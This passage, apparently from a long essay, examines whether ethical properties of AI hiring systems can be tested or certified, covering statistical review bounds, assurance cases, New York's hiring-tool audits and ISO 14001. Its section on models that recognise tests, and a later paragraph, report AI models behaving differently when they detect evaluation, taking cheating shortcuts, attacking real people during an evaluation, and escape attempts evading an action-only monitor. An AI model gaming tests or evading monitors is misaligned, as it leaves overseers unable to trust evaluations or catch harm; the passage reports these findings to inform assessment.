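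Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always decide. But people freeze, put things off and run out of time, and nobody has a proof that a given officer will reach a decision in every emergency. Turing's result applies to people too if human thought is a kind of computation, and even if it isn't, we have no guarantee that they will decide. Few would conclude from this lack of a guarantee that people can't be moral agents.

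The argument also has little to do with the applicant's complaint, because the retailer's system finished its calculation but ranked her too low. A related result, Rice's theorem, is more relevant to a certifier. It implies that no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as sometimes ranking carers lower, unless all programs have the property or none do. But a certifier doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can issue a certificate when she has a proof and refuse when she finds a fault or can't tell. Some good systems will go without certificates, but their suppliers can simplify them until someone can check them.

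### The cost of perfect decisions

The number of combinations grows too quickly for computers as well as human reviewers, so many problems that a computer can solve in principle would take too long in practice. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, gives the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients, some of which taste good separately but terrible together. Tasting all of the roughly one billion possible salads to find the best one would take about 34 years at one salad per second.

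Stenseke surveys dozens of results about problems that moral theories pose, such as predicting consequences or finding arrangements that are good for everyone. Three of these problems are undecidable, like the halting problem. One of the three is planning indefinitely far ahead in surroundings that the planner can only partly observe. Most of the other results concern how much computation the problems require, and many of the problems are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Stenseke concludes on this assumption that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that designers should aim for the best they can achieve with limited resources.

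But a hiring system doesn't have to be perfect to meet its ethical requirements. Stenseke hypothesizes that human morality is limited by what people can feasibly compute, and that a moral theory that requires more of them may need revising. If the same is true of machines, the ethical requirements on a hiring system can't include finding the best of a billion possible shortlists. The results also describe the hardest cases of each problem, and the retailer's cases may be easy.

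Checking a decision can also take much less computation than finding the best one. Suppose the retailer wants the strongest possible shortlist of 2,000 people from 10,000 applicants, with similar selection rates for 30 overlapping groups. Finding that shortlist might be very hard. But if a supplier produces a shortlist, an assessor needs only 30 selection rates to check whether it is within the limits. She could certify that it meets them without knowing whether a stronger shortlist exists.

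Stenseke partly agrees with LaCroix and Luccioni about benchmarks, but for a different reason. A competent moral decision by a classroom robot has little in common with one by a car at high speed, and the time and information available also differ. Stenseke therefore rules out general benchmarks for ethical performance but thinks researchers could establish them for particular fields or problems.

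*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes how a reasoner with limited resources must trade breadth against depth. Breadth, b, is the number of people, groups and relationships it considers separately. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead it follows the consequences. In a simple case of the model, the resources needed are b × (1 + H). With 120 units of resources, a reasoner can look 11 steps ahead if it considers 10 people, groups or relationships, but only two steps ahead if it considers 40.

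In their worked example, a social network has two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. The platform can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Over two steps, sanctioning all three looks better, with a welfare score of −0.088 against −0.297. But the connector's resentment then spreads through the network, and the long-run scores are −0.955 for sanctioning all three and −0.634 for sanctioning only the extremists. A benchmark that followed the consequences for two steps would score the worse policy higher. Too little breadth causes the same loss, because a platform that treats the extremists and the connector as one group can't sanction the extremists alone.

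Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the effect, so the example doesn't show how often real tests go wrong this way. They also assume that the right measure of welfare is already known, which LaCroix and Luccioni say benchmark builders are not entitled to assume. But the trade-off is familiar from hiring. An assessor who treats all women as one group has time to follow them for longer, perhaps to see who is still employed after a year, but she won't notice that women over fifty rarely reach the shortlist.

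### Testing and proving limited properties

None of these arguments counts against testing something narrower than ethics. Talat and colleagues make this point themselves with the example of a seat belt, which protects people without understanding morality. Engineers don't need a theory of ethics to test whether it holds in a crash. Similarly, an assessor can calculate the difference between men's and women's selection rates whether or not there are moral facts.

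For some properties a proof is possible, and a proof is stronger than any benchmark. Suppose the retailer's system scores applicants by a simple formula:

score = 4 × skills rating + 2 × years of experience + 0 × years of career gap.

Two applicants who differ only in their career gaps must get the same score, because the score multiplies career gaps by zero. This holds for every possible applicant, including unusual ones no tester would have thought of, so rare cases are no objection to it.

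But a woman who spent five years caring for her father will usually have five fewer years of experience as a result, which lowers her score by ten points. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the direct effect of the gap, and her complaint is about the effect of having been a carer. The retailer would have to decide whether it is fair to count experience for a job that doesn't need it, and it can't calculate the answer.

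Proofs are much harder for large neural networks than for a formula with three terms. But a method can be useful even if its hardest cases take an enormous amount of computing. Stenseke gives the example of a logic for reasoning about programs, which is still useful for verifying software. Suppliers can also make a proof easier by changing the system. If a small program removes all dates from a CV before the neural network receives it, an assessor can examine that program and prove that the dates never reach the network. She would still need to test whether the network can infer a career gap from other information, such as a sentence about returning to work.

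### Settling the matter for one property

Whether a test can replace judgement therefore has to be settled separately for each property, largely by experiment. For the claim that a system doesn't penalise carers, for example, several assessors could separately label the same 200 ranking decisions as penalties or not. If they disagreed about 40 of them, the definition of a penalty would not be ready to use in a certificate, because the result would depend on who did the assessing. They could then discuss the disagreements, rewrite the definition and test it on 200 new decisions.

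Assessors can agree on a bad definition, so their agreement isn't enough. If the definition mentioned only the direct effect of a gap, the formula with a weight of zero would pass. Someone should therefore check systems that pass for cases where they treated carers badly, with help from carers and recruiters who didn't help write the definition. If such cases keep turning up, the test measures the wrong thing, however consistently assessors apply it.

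The assessor then needs either a proof or a set of tests. The tests must resemble the applications the system will receive, and she has to allow for chance and for models that detect when someone is testing them. She should set a time limit in advance and refuse the certificate if she has no answer by then.

Experiments can't settle how large a penalty is too large, or whether a carer should lose points for having less experience. A named person or body has to decide, publish the reasons and hear objections. Assessing a system against that decision can then be as routine as testing a seat belt.

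Assessors may never agree on some properties, such as whether a system treats applicants with respect, however often they rewrite the definition. The retailer could instead certify something narrower, such as that every rejected applicant receives a reason within ten days. The system could meet that requirement by sending an applicant a standard paragraph about the high quality of the field, and she could still fairly complain that it had not treated her with respect.

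## How much repeated review can show

Suppose several assessors have agreed on what counts as a penalty against carers, so that any of them can tell whether the system imposed one in a given ranking decision. Each decision they check without finding a penalty is some evidence that penalties are rare. Statistical methods can measure how strong this evidence is and how much another review cycle adds to it.

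### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the share of applications that the hiring system mishandles. If an assessor checks n applications, drawn independently and at random, the chance that she finds no fault in any of them is (1 − p)^n. She wants to know how large p could be before a clean result would be surprising, and she counts a chance of 5% as surprising. She therefore solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

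Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an assessor reviews 300 applications and finds none mishandled, she can say with 95% confidence that the system mishandles less than about 1% of applications. That still allows up to 10,000 mishandled applications in a million. To lower that limit to 100 in a million, she would need to review 30,000 applications with the same result, and to lower it to one in a million she would need three million. At five minutes each, reviewing three million would take one person about 140 years of full-time work.

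Confidence therefore grows more slowly with each cycle. If every cycle adds 300 clean applications, the limit is 1% after the first cycle and 0.5% after the second, but the tenth only lowers it from 0.11% to 0.10%. These figures also assume that the system stays the same, while a development cycle is meant to change it. If the team retrains the system before the tenth cycle, only the last 300 of the 3,000 applications directly test the version it wants to release.

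A team can also mislead itself by testing until it passes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if earlier failures are ignored. Suppose the hiring system mishandles 1% of applications, and after each failed check the team makes a correction that has no effect and tests another 300 applications. The team has about an even chance of seeing a round with no errors within 14 rounds. An assessor who saw only that round would report in good faith that the system mishandles less than 1% of applications, so a certificate should also state how many rounds the system failed.

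### Why testing can't show very high reliability

The best-known account of these limits is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). It is about software that people's lives depend on, such as aircraft controls, for which the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

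t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So after 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. To have even odds of a billion more clean hours, the observer would need to have seen a billion already. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, put this at about 115,000 years, or about 115 years with 1,000 copies running at once. If we count applications instead of hours, after 300 clean ones the retailer has a 0.6% chance (300 / 50,300) of handling its next 50,000 without a fault.

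Finding and correcting faults has diminishing returns too. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They attribute this to testers tending to find the faults that cause frequent failures early on, which leaves faults that are harder to find and cause failures less often.

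Review cycles therefore probably don't each halve the chance of a remaining problem. Suppose the hiring system has one fault that wrongs 1 applicant in 100 and another that wrongs 1 in 10,000. A cycle that checks 300 applications has a 95% chance of encountering the common fault but only a 3% chance of encountering the rare one. After ten cycles, there is still a 74% chance that nobody has seen the rare fault, which would wrong about 100 people in a million decisions. Corrections can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next correction is as likely to make them worse as better.

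A good record with earlier products is limited evidence that the next one will be good. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier whose review process had produced eight good systems in a row could claim only a 90% chance that the ninth would be good. Even that assumes that the supplier knows the first eight were good and that the ninth is similar to them, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. A process certificate has the same limits when buyers take it as evidence about the next product.

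Yet authorities do certify aircraft, and flying is very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers begin with good reason to believe the software has few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident that it has none, n hours without failure make another 10 × n likely. The authorities also initially need assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, rather than for an aircraft's whole working life. Experience from those months then supports the next stage.

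The retailer could copy the gradual start by using the system for one kind of job while recruiters still read every application. The prior confidence is harder to copy. Bloomfield and Rushby say it requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which developers rarely have of a large neural network. A ranking learned from past hiring decisions will also almost certainly treat somebody unfairly, so nobody could reasonably start out 95% sure that it has no ethical faults. Someone could be that sure of a much simpler system, such as a program that removes dates from CVs.

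Another response is to reduce how reliable the software needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of British nuclear guidelines, which never let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The retailer could have recruiters read a random tenth of the low-ranked applications, which would give some applicants a second chance and reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for.

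### Estimating what reviewers have missed

The zero-failure bound applies only to faults that the assessor would recognise. A team also needs some idea of how many issues it has overlooked. Ecologists have methods for a similar problem, estimating how many fish live in a lake from the few they catch.

Suppose two people review the hiring system separately. One lists 20 ethical issues and the other lists 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's issues. If she finds half of all issues, her 15 are half of the total, which is

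20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they have found 25 different issues, so an estimated 5 remain.

With such small numbers, a small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the lists had shared 12 issues, the same formula would give 2 undiscovered issues, and if they had shared 8, it would give about 10. The estimate is also less reliable when reviewers think alike. Two engineers from the same course will tend to list the same issues, and the large overlap will make it look as though few remain.

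Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar difficulty with having separate teams write programs for the same task in the hope that the programs won't fail together. Experiments found that such programs fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone, as some ethical issues are. Suppose there are 40 issues, half of them easy and half hard, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding an easy one and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each will list 18 issues, with 13 in common, so the estimated total is about 25. They will have found 23 between them, so they will think 2 remain when the true number is 17, even though neither influenced the other.

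Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good developed another estimate, which needs no second reviewer. Suppose the team has recorded 40 findings over several sprints and sorted them into kinds, and 6 kinds have come up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 6 / 40, or 15%. The estimate comes from treating each of the 40 findings in turn as the latest. In 6 of those 40 cases, the latest finding would have been the first of its kind.

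The computer scientist Marcel Böhme brought this method to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats a program's behaviours as an ecologist treats species. A tester runs the program on many automatically generated inputs and counts the behaviours that have appeared only once. If there are few of these compared with the number of inputs, the next input is unlikely to reveal anything new, and the tester has a reason to stop.

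For the retailer's team, 15% is the chance that any one finding is of a new kind. If the next cycle produces 8 findings, the chance that at least one is of a new kind is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%. This could help the team apply the cost-benefit stopping rule, which requires an estimate of the chance that another cycle will change the team's decision. However, a new kind of finding may be too trivial to change it.

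The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its findings. Suppose two of the six kinds are "penalises carers" and "penalises people returning from illness". If the team merges them into "penalises career gaps", only four kinds have come up exactly once, and the estimate drops to 10% although the findings are the same. A team that wants to stop reviewing could lower the estimate by using broader categories, so the categories should be set before the review starts.

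### What the estimates assume

The two-reviewer estimate requires independent reviewers and a set of issues that doesn't change between reviews. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist, but it assumes that the next finding will come from the same source as the first 40. All of these methods, including the zero-failure bound, apply to real use only if real use resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. A hiring system that ranks shop assistants well may rank warehouse managers badly.

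A holist about reasons rejects the closed list. She may also object to counting issues the way one counts fish, because how much one issue matters can depend on the others. For example, the lack of an explanation for a low rank may be a minor fault when recruiters check every ranking and a serious one when they don't. For the same reason, she will be suspicious of claims that a test resembles real use. She has no special objection to independence, which the team can investigate like any other fact.

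The figures are still useful despite her objections. If the two-reviewer method gives an estimate of 20 remaining issues, the team has a strong reason to continue, whatever it thinks about holism. A low estimate is much weaker evidence for stopping, because it leaves out any issue that neither reviewer would recognise. If both assume that it is acceptable for a machine to rank job applicants, the objection to doing so will appear on neither list and won't raise the estimate.

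### Models that recognise tests

Unlike aircraft software, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

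A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

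Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one artificial task.

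Anthropic's figures don't establish the direction of the effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

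Models can also mistake reality for a test. During one of AISI's security evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated.

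The zero-failure bound describes behaviour under the conditions of the test. If a model treats carers properly only when it detects signs of a test, 300,000 clean test cases are no better evidence of how it treats real applicants than 300. A simple scoring formula can't recognise a test, but a hiring system built on a language model might detect one when it receives two CVs that differ only in a five-year gap. The assessor can avoid this problem by sampling decisions the system has already made about real applicants. This is possible only after release, which is another reason to use the system for a small number of jobs at first.

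### Stopping when no known doubt matters

Engineers who can't test a system for long enough often rely on an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated setting. The team lists its doubts and ends the review when none of those it knows about would change the decision, rather than when it has counted enough clean cases.

For the hiring system, the main claim might be that a career gap does not lower an applicant's rank for jobs that need no recent experience. The team could divide this into smaller claims. One, supported by a proof, is that dates never reach the scoring program. Another, supported by a set of paired CVs, is that the program doesn't infer gaps from other text. The argument also needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, in this case that a gap can't affect the ranking in any other way.

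Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims and the side-claim together to entail the main claim, so that doubts have "nowhere to hide". This is an advantage over a collection of test results, because a critic can see exactly which statement to attack. But the side-claim brings back the open list of considerations, since the team can't prove that it has thought of every way a gap might matter. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting such a claim with evidence that the team diligently used a well-accepted method to search for hazards. That is reasonable, but a diligent search doesn't prove that the list is complete.

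One standard for when to stop reviewing is indefeasibility, which *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes from the theory of knowledge. A belief is indefeasible if it has no defeater, which is a fact that would undermine the reason for the belief if the believer learned it. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so she is right by luck. Her belief has a defeater, because she would have no reason to trust the clock if she learned that it had stopped.

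A team can accept some remaining doubts under this standard if it has examined them and is confident they wouldn't change its decision. For example, it might know that the program misreads about one CV in 5,000 with an unusual layout, and decide this is tolerable because recruiters read those CVs themselves. But in their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby say that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts the team doesn't know about. Taken literally, this would mean that hardly any review of an AI system could ever stop.

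Rushby offers a more practical version, in which a team may stop when it can't imagine any new information that would change its mind. A team can meet this condition, but whether it does depends partly on its imagination. A team whose members have similar backgrounds may meet it more easily, and would then stop sooner with a worse system. Rushby acknowledges the objection about unknown unknowns and replies that the standard is valuable because it is so demanding. It does force a team to argue that it has thought of everything, but a good argument for that can still be wrong.

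Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this in an example about the reliability of a tested system. They identify two doubts about a statistical model but aren't sure these are the only ones, so they add a third box to the diagram, labeled "other doubts". An ethical assurance case should probably always have such a box.

Counting resolved doubts doesn't show how thorough a review was. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of how many of its listed doubts a team has resolved. A team that listed 5 doubts and resolved them all would score 5 out of 5, while a more thorough team might score 38 out of 40. The first score looks better, although the second team has probably done more to protect applicants.

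Even the known part requires very high confidence in each claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that an AI system wouldn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If the retailer's team were 90% sure of each of seven independent claims, it would be only 48% sure that all seven were true. Barrett and colleagues add that independent arguments for the same claim might raise confidence in it.

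The team can search for doubts more systematically. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters from real software into seven broad categories. These could serve as a checklist, though a list drawn from past cases may miss doubts that are new to the next one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to argue the opposite of the main claim. Outsiders can be good at finding doubts. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe. The retailer could pay a group of carers to write the case against its system.

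Christopher Burr and David Leslie adapt assurance cases to ethics in *Ethical assurance* (2022). They propose that a team build a structured argument that a system meets goals such as fairness and explainability while designing, developing and deploying it. Such an argument suits the hiring system better than a single test would, because it can combine proofs, measurements and records of discussions with the people affected. An applicant could also dispute a particular step in the argument.

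Ethics nevertheless adds a doubt that engineers seldom face, about what counts as a failure. An aircraft's makers and their critics agree that a crash is a failure, so they can argue about whether one will happen. The retailer and a rejected carer may disagree about whether scoring her lower for having less experience is a failure. Their disagreement concerns the main claim, and the team could answer every technical objection without resolving it.

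Monitoring after release can catch some problems the team failed to imagine, but Barrett and colleagues note that nobody can be sure a monitor will detect problems of an unknown kind. Monitors also miss problems of known kinds. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's least protected simulated environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off a monitor that checked only the model's actions. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

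Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that a system's users can recover from problems that nobody foresaw. For the retailer, that could mean keeping rejected applications for a year and holding back a few vacancies each season. If someone later raises a doubt that nobody had listed, recruiters can reread the affected applications while there are still jobs to offer.

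## Whether certified processes and audits have improved conduct

To find out whether certificates and audits do any good, we need to know whether people followed the certified process, whether following it changed their decisions, and whether the people affected were better off. For example, a certificate for a retailer's record-keeping policy doesn't prove that the retailer kept rejected job applications, and recruiters can't reread them unless it did.

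The retailer's supplier could earn a certificate for testing every update on pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap. Its developers might still skip the tests when a deadline is close, or run them all and release every update regardless of the results. Even if they held back a faulty update, carers might not benefit, because recruiters could still reject people with career gaps. Most studies measure only one of three things: whether developers follow the process, whether it changes what they release, or whether it helps the people affected. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

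### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) code of ethics affects developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly selected group of 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, and saw a short version of it. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

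The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could either copy data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code would stay late (41 of 49), as would 84% of those who hadn't (47 of 56).

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites this result to argue that the AI industry needs regulation because guidelines are not enough. Regulation may be needed, but the experiment can't rule out a modest effect from the code. With groups of 49 and 56, a simple comparison of percentages would detect a ten-point improvement only about one time in six. The code would have to change the answers of about 27 people in every hundred for the comparison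 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The comparison group had also read that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. Software engineering researchers in the pilot interviews were reluctant to discuss their own dilemmas, so the experiment measured what participants said they would do. They could choose one of two options or mark "unsure". McNamara and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample and of relying on stated intentions. They also cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

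More encouragingly, they also found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal would write software to cheat a test, while the other students were significantly more willing to. Real cases may influence developers more than principles do. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and the students who knew about the scandal may already have cared more about ethics.

The experiment is also poor evidence about structured deliberation, because reading a code of ethics takes a few minutes, whereas a method such as EDAP takes up part of every sprint. Corrêa and colleagues describe interviews at three Finnish health start-ups, where developers sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to act on them. A regular review might have given them one, but with three companies and no comparison group, the interviews can't show whether it would have changed the products.

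### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has been a much larger trial, involving real employers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

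The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The retailer's system shortlisted 19% of women and 20.7% of men, so the ratio for women is 0.92. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The law also doesn't require figures on age, so the retailer could publish the 0.92 ratio without mentioning that only 8% of women over fifty were shortlisted.

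For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In late 2023 they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

Nobody can tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers that showed no sign of complying were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. The retailer could argue that its recruiters make the real decisions, even though they rarely look below the top fifth of the list. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't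 apply to them. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but not the ones that were required to and didn't.

There is some evidence that the law changed employers' decisions. One employer said it complied by not using its automated tools for jobs in New York. Another took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, without explanation. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, so an employer's lawyers may think it safer to withhold the audit and risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day. The law may therefore have affected what some employers publish more than how they hire.

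Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found nine such ratios out of 386. The two results are closer than they look, although the studies cover different sets of audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about half of reports that size would contain at least one.

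Both figures are unreliable measures of discrimination. Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the worst case, if all of those applicants belonged to the group in question and none was selected, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption about who was missing, 28% could have been. An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies, which may include few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random number function.

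It is even harder to tell whether hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them, and some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Audits weren't required before the law took effect, so researchers lack a comparable baseline. Wright and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

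The city also did little to find out who was complying. New York's State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that DCWP received very few complaints and never checked whether its system was picking them up. The low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that applicants were content.

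DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement, including of rules on algorithms. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of these tools, though its title mentions their impact on employees and not on applicants who were not hired.

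The first years of Local Law 144 are good evidence that an audit requirement can fail when employers decide whether it applies and the regulator rarely checks, but much weaker evidence against bias audits themselves.

### Standards for safety-critical software

Certified processes may have worked better in aviation, where manufacturers have followed strict software standards for decades and flying is very safe. But in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council found too little systematic data on software failures to measure how well different methods prevent them. The committee wanted developers to state what their software can be relied on to do and to support this with direct evidence, because following a prescribed process was not enough. It also thought that strict standards might help partly by encouraging a culture of care. If so, a company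 that copied the paperwork without the culture would benefit less.

In 2015, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a report on a workshop about how to assess such standards. They argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is already an experiment, but nobody learns from it because nobody planned to collect the data.

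Aviation's safety record can't show whether software standards make flying safer, because nearly all software in modern airliners follows the same family of standards, leaving no comparable fleet without them. Trained pilots, backup systems and accident investigators may also prevent crashes that software faults would otherwise cause. Good engineers might have written much the same programs without the standards.

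Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) describes British checks on military aircraft software that had already gone through certification. The checks found remaining faults, with no clear difference in frequency between software built to the strictest level of a standard and software built to the next level down. This casts some doubt on whether the strictest level's extra requirements were worth their cost. But the comparison included no uncertified software, and it counted faults in code, few of which would ever endanger an aircraft.

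### ISO 14001 and pollution

Environmental management offers better data, because pollution can be measured whether or not a factory has a certificate. ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is the main international standard for environmental management systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation manages its work, and it doesn't limit how much a factory may pollute.

Some findings are favourable. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) compared certified and uncertified facilities among more than 3,000 American sites that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more. Because the study compared outcomes, it is stronger evidence than a survey asking managers whether certification had helped.

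The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose certified factories cut their emissions by 10% in the two years after certification, while uncertified ones cut theirs by 4%, a gap of six percentage points. If the gap was already five points in the two years before, only one point is left to attribute to the certificate. Potoski and Prakash took account of each facility's past emissions and compliance, and used statistical methods to correct for the choice to join. These corrections make their result more credible, but they depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check, and the facilities reported their own emissions.

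A smaller study was less encouraging. *ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry* (Philippe Barla, 2007) followed 37 plants monthly from 1997 to 2003. Certification did not reduce the plants' discharges of suspended solids or the amount of waste water, and results for another pollutant were mixed. Monthly data let Barla compare the same plant before and after certification, but with so few plants, one or two unusual ones could affect the result.

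Olivier Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 studies in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (2018) and found that the reported effects were mostly positive. It would be surprising if so many researchers had found benefits where there were none. However, many studies in this field rely on what managers say about their own companies, and managers who have spent money on a certificate have a reason to think it worked.

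The differences between certified companies may matter more than the average. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that, among facilities with the same ISO 14001 certificate, those that had implemented the standard thoroughly performed better than those that had done so superficially. Cihon and colleagues worry about such symbolic adoption in AI. The finding implies that a buyer could learn more from how a supplier uses its management system than from the fact that it has one.

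Together, these studies make it likely that a certified management system can modestly improve outcomes when a company uses it seriously. Hiring systems may be a harder case, because a retailer may save no money when it stops penalising carers. A factory that uses less solvent saves money and pollutes less, so a manager can favour the change for either reason.

### Two certified failures

Failures of certification are easier to find than measured successes. Two of these failures show how a company can keep its certificate while departing from the standards it was certified to meet.

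TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) under European law. PIP documented the use of medical-grade silicone but filled many implants with cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants, and a British government review later found them at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

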